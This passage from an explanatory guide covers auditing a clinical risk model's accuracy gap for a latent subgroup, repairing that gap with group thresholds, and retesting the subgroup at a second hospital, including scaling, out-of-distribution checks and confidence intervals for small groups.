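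They also compared two repairs that leave the model unchanged. Choosing a separate threshold for each insurance group reduced the gap in all 48 runs, from an average of 51 points to 22. Adjusting each group's predicted risks to match its actual risks improved calibration in 33 runs but narrowed the gap in only 19. A hospital could set a separate threshold for group 31, since the frozen rule can identify the group's new members, but it would have to check the effect on the measure it cares about.

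### Taking the group to a second hospital

All the patients so far came from one hospital, so the gap could depend on that hospital's equipment or how it records diagnoses. Neither the UK Biobank audit nor the cardiomegaly audit tested its groups elsewhere.

The second hospital should run the encoder and assignment rule on its own patients without refitting either. It also has to scale each measurement with the first hospital's mean and standard deviation. If the average age is 60 at the first hospital and 70 at the second, with a standard deviation of 15 at both, a 75-year-old is one standard deviation above average on the first hospital's scale but only a third of one on the second's. Using the second hospital's scale might therefore put the patient in a different group. Differences in units or missing tests can also change a patient's group.

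The mixture assigns every patient to one of the 50 groups, even patients unlike any it was fitted on. The auditor can therefore check how accurately the autoencoder reconstructs the new patients' records. If it is much less accurate than it was for the original patients, the new patients' positions on the map are unreliable. If many of the new patients lie where the mixture's density p(z) is very low, they are far from all the original patients, and their group labels mean little. She should also check that the new members of group 31 resemble the original members in ordinary measurements.

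If enough patients fall into the group, she compares the model's accuracy for them with its accuracy for the second hospital's other patients. Comparing it with the first hospital's 90% would not separate a weakness in this group from a general loss of accuracy at the new site. Such losses are common. When Glocker and colleagues tested each of their models on the other collection, its AUCs were usually a little lower than those of the model trained on that collection.

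The exchange also gave some evidence about what caused the disparity. Both models wrongly cleared about 23% of ill Black patients on CheXpert films and 25% on MIMIC-CXR films. The disparity on each collection was similar whichever model was used, which suggests that it came mainly from the test data. But White patients supplied 78% of the training films in both collections, so the models could also share a weakness.

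A second hospital may need its own alarm settings as well, because an alarm tuned on one population may be far too sensitive, or not sensitive enough, in another. Roy and colleagues simulated a monitor that tracks a performance gap over time and warns when it widens. At the main setting, the monitor caught 40 of 48 planted changes and gave 27 false alarms. All 27 false alarms came from one of the three simulated cohorts, and seven of the eight missed changes came from another.

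Group 31 may also be nearly empty at the second hospital. With 10,000 patients, the auditor would expect about 200 members. Suppose she finds 30, and the model is right for 26 of them, or 87%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 69% to 96%, so the result is compatible with no gap and with a gap of 20 points. She should report the expected and actual member counts with this interval, and describe the gap as untested at that hospital.

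She also needs to know why the group is missing. If most members at the first hospital were elderly patients with kidney disease, she can search the second hospital's records for such patients and check which groups the encoder assigns them to. If there are hardly any, the second hospital probably treats a different population, and it should repeat the test if that changes. If there are hundreds and the encoder assigns them to other groups, its grouping has not carried over to the second hospital. She can then measure the model's accuracy in these patients, as long as she reports this as a test of the description and not of group 31.
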